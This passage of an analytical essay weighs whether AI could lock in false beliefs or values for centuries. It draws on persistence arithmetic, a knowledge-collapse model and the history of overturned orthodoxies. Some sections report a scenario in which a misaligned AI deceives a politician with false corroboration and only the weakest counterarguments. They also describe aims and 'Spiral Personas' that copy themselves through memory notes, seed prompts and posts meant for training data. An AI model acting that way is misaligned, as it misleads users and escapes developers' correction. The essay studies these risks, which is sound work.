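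People nevertheless found the relayed sweetener texts more credible. Ratings rose from 3.8 to 4.4 out of 7 for the cautious text and from 3.4 to 4.3 for the assertive one. The researchers measured credibility only for these texts. They had written the originals to sound unusually cautious or sure, so readers may just have preferred a more ordinary tone. Relaying an ordinary news report might increase its credibility much less.

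## Whether such loops could fix beliefs for the long term

Most of the effects that researchers have measured lasted for minutes, weeks or months. Lock-in can mean something much longer. *Here Are The Pathways*, an essay on how lock-in might come about, uses the word for a feature of the world that stays stable for centuries or more. Chatbots are far too new to test that directly, so the case for it rests on four premises:

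1. People get most of their information through AI systems.
2. Those systems share many of their errors, so asking another one often brings back the same mistake.
3. The usual sources of correction weaken, because people check less and do less research of their own.
4. People who distrust AI lose out to people who trust it.

If all of this remains true, a false belief could spread until hardly anyone has both the evidence to correct it and the influence to make others listen.

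### What lasting a century requires

Suppose a false belief has the same chance of falling every year.

| Chance of falling each year | Lasts 10 years | Lasts 100 years | Lasts 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | 0.003% | practically never |
| 1% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

For a false belief to have an even chance of lasting a century, its chance of being corrected in any given year must be below about 0.7%. Slightly weaker correction is therefore not enough. A loop that cut the yearly chance from 50% to 10% would keep people wrong about five times as long on average, but would almost never produce lock-in.

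Even if most false beliefs are short-lived, a few could still become locked in. Suppose 99 out of 100 false beliefs each have a 50% chance of being abandoned every year, and the other one has a 0.1% chance. After a century, the 99 will almost certainly be gone, but the other one will probably remain.

### One channel, similar mistakes

Most of what people learn doesn't yet come through AI, but the share that does is growing. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, a 2026 essay on an AI safety forum, gives examples from government. In January 2026 the US defense secretary announced that the chatbot Grok would join Google's AI on the Pentagon's network, and many legislative staff already use AI assistants to summarise bills. AI also reaches people who avoid it, since a voter who has never used a chatbot may read a newspaper whose reporters use one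 all day. *Sociopolitical risks of AI* warns that journalists, policymakers and citizens increasingly consult the same systems, so their conclusions may converge.

Hossain and colleagues found that leading models share some errors but not all, so one model could catch another's mistakes. Suppose everyone uses the same model, and a false belief has a 1% chance of being exposed each year. The belief then has a 37% chance of lasting a century. With four models that each have an independent 1% chance of exposing it each year, that chance drops to 2%. If the four models always miss the false belief together, the chance stays at 37%.

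The forum essay's author doubts that rival models will help much. A rival would need a motive to expose the mistake and access to the conversation in which it came up. People who see two AIs disagree might ignore the disagreement or side with the AI they prefer. Still, AI companies compete for customers, so they have a reason to publicise one another's mistakes.

Beliefs could also become fixed without any shared error. *A Sketch of AI-Driven Epistemic Lock-In*, a work of speculative fiction from 2025, describes rival AI systems that each serve one ideological group. Betting and competition favour the accurate systems at first, but later each group settles into a worldview that is hard to test. People would keep arguing, but hardly anyone would change sides.

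### Good reasons to trust AI

According to the forum essay, trusting a very capable AI will usually be in a person's own interest, so it is misleading to imagine a salesman, as people who worry about AI persuasion tend to do. In the essay's main example, a politician's AI has been right about many surprising things. It then falsely reports that a long-serving adviser is working against the politician, and nothing shows that this claim needs checking more than the others. Remarks by the chief of staff and a think tank's report seem to confirm it, but both trace back to the same AI. When the politician asks for the evidence on the other side, the AI supplies only the weakest arguments.

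The essay assumes the worst case, in which the AI is trying to deceive people and nobody has taken precautions. Even then, its author doesn't expect AI to convince anyone that 1 + 1 = 3. But false corroboration can arise without deceit, as it does when the retailer's reviews confirm one another because a manager filed them.

Another prediction in the essay is that people who distrust AI will fall behind, because checking slows them down. This holds only when the errors cost less than the checking would. If accepting the assistant's answers unchecked saves the retailer £100,000 a year and the false belief about the courier costs it £20,000, the retailer will still do better than a rival that checks everything. If the belief costs £150,000, the rival will do better. In either case, a competitor that trusts its assistant on most things but spends £5,000 finding out why its sofas are late will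 do better than both.

Competition therefore rewards trusting AI, but also choosing well which of its answers to check. The errors that persist under competition are those that do little harm to the people who hold them. A voter with a mistaken view of trade policy, for instance, suffers almost none of the consequences of that mistake.

### When accurate advice stops people learning

An error could also last because nobody knows enough to correct it. In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (2026), Acemoglu and colleagues model how AI could leave people without that knowledge even if its advice is accurate.

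In the model, a good decision needs general knowledge, such as how a disease works, and specific knowledge, such as one patient's symptoms. Specific knowledge is useless without general knowledge. People learn mainly to solve their own problems, but their effort also adds a little to the general knowledge that everyone shares, as when a programmer tracks down a bug and posts the fix. The AI gives advice only about the specific problem. As this advice gets better, people make less effort and add less to general knowledge.

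The stock changes as follows:

1/*X*′ = 1/(*X* + *λSe*) + *v*

- *X* is the precision of general knowledge now, and *X*′ its precision in the next period.
- *e* is how much effort each person puts into learning.
- *S* is the size of the community that pools what it learns.
- *λ* is how much general knowledge a unit of effort produces.
- *v* is how fast the world changes, which makes old knowledge go out of date.

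Effort also depends on *X*, because studying your own case is more useful when you understand the general principles. When knowledge falls, people therefore make less effort, and knowledge falls further.

Whether the decline stops depends on how sharply people cut their effort. Setting *X*′ equal to *X* gives the effort that keeps knowledge steady:

*λSe* = *vX*²/(1 − *vX*).

When *X* is small, this is roughly *vX*², so the effort required shrinks with the square of *X*. The payoff from learning shrinks only with the square root of *X*. If a 1% fall in the payoff cuts effort by *ε*%, actual effort shrinks with *X* to the power *ε*/2.

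Suppose knowledge is already scarce and falls to a hundredth of its level. The effort required to maintain it falls to a ten-thousandth. If *ε* is 2, actual effort falls only to a hundredth, which is more than enough, and knowledge recovers. If *ε* is 6, effort falls to a millionth and knowledge keeps shrinking. The dividing line is *ε* = 4, which leads to three possible outcomes:

| How sharply people cut effort | Accuracy of AI advice | Long-run general knowledge |
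|---|---|---|
| *ε* below 4 | Any | Recovers from any starting point above zero, but to a lower level if AI is more accurate |
| *ε* above 4 | Below a threshold | Stays high if it starts high enough, otherwise vanishes |
| *ε* above 4 | Above the threshold | Vanishes from any starting point |

More accurate AI advice can help people up to a point, but beyond that it does harm. The most helpful level of accuracy may be close to the threshold at which knowledge vanishes. In very large communities with *ε* above 4, the paper's formulas put it at more than 80% of that threshold. A larger community can tolerate only slightly more accurate AI. Growing from a thousand people to a million raises the threshold about as much as growing from a million to a billion. The paper suggests that regulators could make AI advice less precise, but they would first have to know where the threshold lies.

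The paper is purely theoretical and doesn't estimate *ε*. It notes that professional standards keep *ε* down, since a medical student has to study for years however good the AI is. It also cites falling activity on Stack Overflow, and on Wikipedia in areas where ChatGPT is a good substitute. The decline is decent evidence that people now share less, but it doesn't show that their effort would fall towards zero.

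The formula also implies that knowledge of an unchanging subject never declines, because *v* is then zero, so anatomy should be safer than investment advice. If the model is extended so that AI produces general knowledge itself, the collapse stops at a low level instead of zero. The paper describes this as realistic where software can check AI's results, as in board games and formal proofs.

Lost knowledge also differs from a locked-in belief. People in this model know how little they know, so one good piece of evidence would move them a long way. Lock-in would require them to be both ignorant and confident, as people are in Qiu and colleagues' model when they trust the AI too much. *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) suggests this could happen because people who let an AI form their beliefs may still experience those beliefs as their own, and so feel no need to check them.

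### Stickier ideologies

In *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021), Barnes argues that persuasive AI could change which ideologies succeed. Ideologies that urge their followers to convert others already tend to grow, but children often drift away from their parents' views, and an ideology that is badly wrong about the facts is at some disadvantage. An AI tutor or companion that promoted one ideology every day could weaken both limits. Parents who feared manipulation by another group's AI might then allow their children only AI that shared the family's views. At the extreme, Barnes foresees ideological groups that have completely cut themselves off from one another, or stable authoritarian rule.

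Even temporary persuasion could fix beliefs for the long term. Barnes points out that people only need to come back before the effect wears off. Most of the effect of a single conversation fades within months, but someone who talks to the same AI companion every evening returns long before then.

Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, argues in a comment on *Risks from AI persuasion* that AI could fix beliefs for the long term even without charming chatbots. In Kokotajlo's scenario, AI cuts the cost of censorship a hundredfold and doubles the effect of propaganda. Ideologies whose supporters have the technology then gain territory from the others and become more dogmatic.

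Those two figures are assumptions, and Kokotajlo asks for historical data on what censorship costs and how well propaganda works. Barnes also has doubts, arguing that evolution should have made people hard for strangers to manipulate and that past worries about declining public reasoning mostly proved wrong. Barnes puts the risk at perhaps a tenth of the risk from AI systems that pursue the wrong goals. The results from real chats in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* are mixed and don't settle the matter either.

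### Aims and personas that copy themselves

An aim might also persist inside AI systems with little help from people. Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* (2025) considers models that keep a memory across many tasks. If one copy of a model in ten thousand developed an unwanted aim and wrote a note about it, some of the later copies that read the note could adopt the aim and write notes of their own. Aims that involve influencing the future are more likely to spread this way because they give a copy a reason to write the note. Tests before release could miss the problem, since the aim would have been rare or absent then.

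Redwood Research calls this risk speculative and acknowledges there are no clear examples yet. Developers can also wipe the memory and return the model to its original state, which should end the spread if they notice it in time, much as cheating mostly stopped in Vaid's agent teams once the shared record was gone.

Personas that spread from user to user are better documented. For *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025), Lopez searched through hundreds of Reddit accounts, many belonging to people who believed they had "awakened" a being inside a chatbot, usually ChatGPT running the model GPT-4o. Lopez calls these characters Spiral Personas, because they write about spirals so much. With their users' help, they spread through several kinds of text:

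- *Seeds* are short prompts that bring out a similar persona when someone else pastes them into a chatbot. Lopez tried a few on a newer version of ChatGPT, and about half worked.
- *Spores* are files that describe one persona in enough detail for it to reappear in a new chat or on another company's model.
- *Manifestos* are long posts about AI consciousness. Many of them have the explicit purpose of getting these ideas into the training data of future models.

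In CivAI's *Parasitic AI*, about 30% of cases went on to a project such as spreading seeds. This is an unusually pure loop of adopted answers, since people post AI text where other users and later models will find it.

*Persona Parasitology* (2026) treats the underlying pattern of ideas as the thing that spreads, and the persona as a symptom of it. A persona can therefore be kind and sincere while the pattern behind it spreads in ways that harm its users. If this view is right, distinct strains should have appeared by late 2026, some suited to long private relationships and others to mass posting. According to the essay, continued uniformity would be evidence against the view. The essay also mentions that developers replace their models within months, which is a serious obstacle for any such pattern.

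Lopez went looking for these cases, so the report can't show how common they are or how many new ones each case causes. Nearly all of them came from one company's chatbot, and probably from one model, so changes by that company might end most of the spread. A persona that kept appearing across several generations of models, among users who had never seen a seed, would be much better evidence of a lasting effect.

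### What usually breaks a false consensus

False orthodoxies have fallen before, including some with powerful protectors. Soviet authorities backed Trofim Lysenko's rejection of genetics for decades and imprisoned some of his critics, but he lost their support in the mid-1960s. Most geologists dismissed the idea that continents move, which Alfred Wegener proposed in 1912, until measurements of the sea floor persuaded them in the 1960s. In both cases the evidence came from sources that the orthodoxy's defenders didn't control, such as foreign laboratories or new instruments.

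However, false beliefs have lasted for centuries even without AI. Astronomers put the Earth at the centre of the universe for about 1,400 years after Ptolemy. The historical record can also understate how long false beliefs last, because any that were never overturned would still look true.

AI could speed up correction by producing fresh evidence. A proof that passes a proof checker is correct regardless of earlier AI answers, and an AI system that analyses new measurements can reach conclusions that contradict its training data. AI could also make old claims easier to trace. AI agents could do much of the reading that Puy and colleagues did to trace two irrigation figures, and repeat it for thousands of others.

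*AI for epistemics* (2026), an essay from the research organisation Forethought, argues that good tools help people recognise and build better ones, so improvements could compound just as errors do. The essay also predicts some self-correction, but considers it fairly likely that public reasoning will become much better or much worse than ever. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* describes how the bad outcome could sustain itself if untrustworthy tools keep recommending themselves to people who already trust them. The persuasive skill that helps AI correct false beliefs can also spread them. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) showed that models can argue people into conspiracy theories.

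### Values, which no outcome can correct

A photograph of a misprinted label can show that the courier wasn't to blame, but whether the retailer ought to put low prices ahead of drivers' pay is a value judgment that no photograph can settle. If the assistant keeps recommending low prices and the managers come to agree, late deliveries will never show the managers that they were wrong.

Training makes this difference larger. Developers can ask people whether a philosophical argument persuaded them, but nobody has a good test of whether the argument is correct, as another comment on *Risks from AI persuasion* points out. Similarly, a commenter on *AI for epistemics* says AI has progressed quickly in mathematics and programming, where feedback is quick, and slowly in philosophy and long-term strategy.

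Values face some pressure from outside. Drivers can complain or strike, and people sometimes notice that two of their principles conflict. Stability isn't always bad, since few people would want a society to reconsider whether slavery is wrong every fifty years. The worry is that a value could become fixed before people have thought it through.

Even a short-lived loop could have lasting effects if it influenced what people believed when they chose to fix their values. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* describes ways people might one day fix values deliberately, such as passing them on perfectly to each generation or altering their own minds so that they can't doubt.

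How likely this is remains a matter of judgement. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, the philosopher William MacAskill expects the uncertainty about how good the future will be, measured as a variance, to shrink by about a third this century. *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, objects that MacAskill hasn't shown how anything short of a lasting takeover by advanced AI would fix values. The post adds that even a power that ruled the Earth would meet alien competitors in about a billion years. That would be too late to rule out values staying fixed for centuries.

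### What would change the estimate

Several measurements would make lasting lock-in look more or less likely:

| What to measure | More likely if | Less likely if |
|---|---|---|
| Errors of rival models | They become more alike | They stay different, and rivals expose them |
| Time until AI answers reflect a correction | It grows with each generation of models | It shrinks |
| First-hand research in fields that use AI heavily | It declines | It holds steady, or AI adds to it |
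| Organisations that check AI answers | They lose business even when the AI was wrong | They gain from catching its mistakes |
| Personas and unwanted aims | They survive new models and wiped memories | They disappear with the model or the memory |
| People's values after years of AI use | They move towards the AI's and stay there | They vary, and keep changing for reasons people can explain |

Researchers could measure the speed of correction fairly cheaply. They could collect 2,000 claims that good evidence has overturned, such as findings from retracted medical papers, and ask the leading assistants about them every month. Most of the false claims would probably disappear from the answers quickly, and researchers could learn from the rest what makes an error last. If 200 remained after a few years, researchers could track them for another five. If each had a 1% chance of being corrected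 per year, about ten would be corrected in that time, and at 0.1% only about one would. An error's chance of lasting a century would be 37% at the first rate and 90% at the second. Researchers studying values would have no list of overturned claims to start from.
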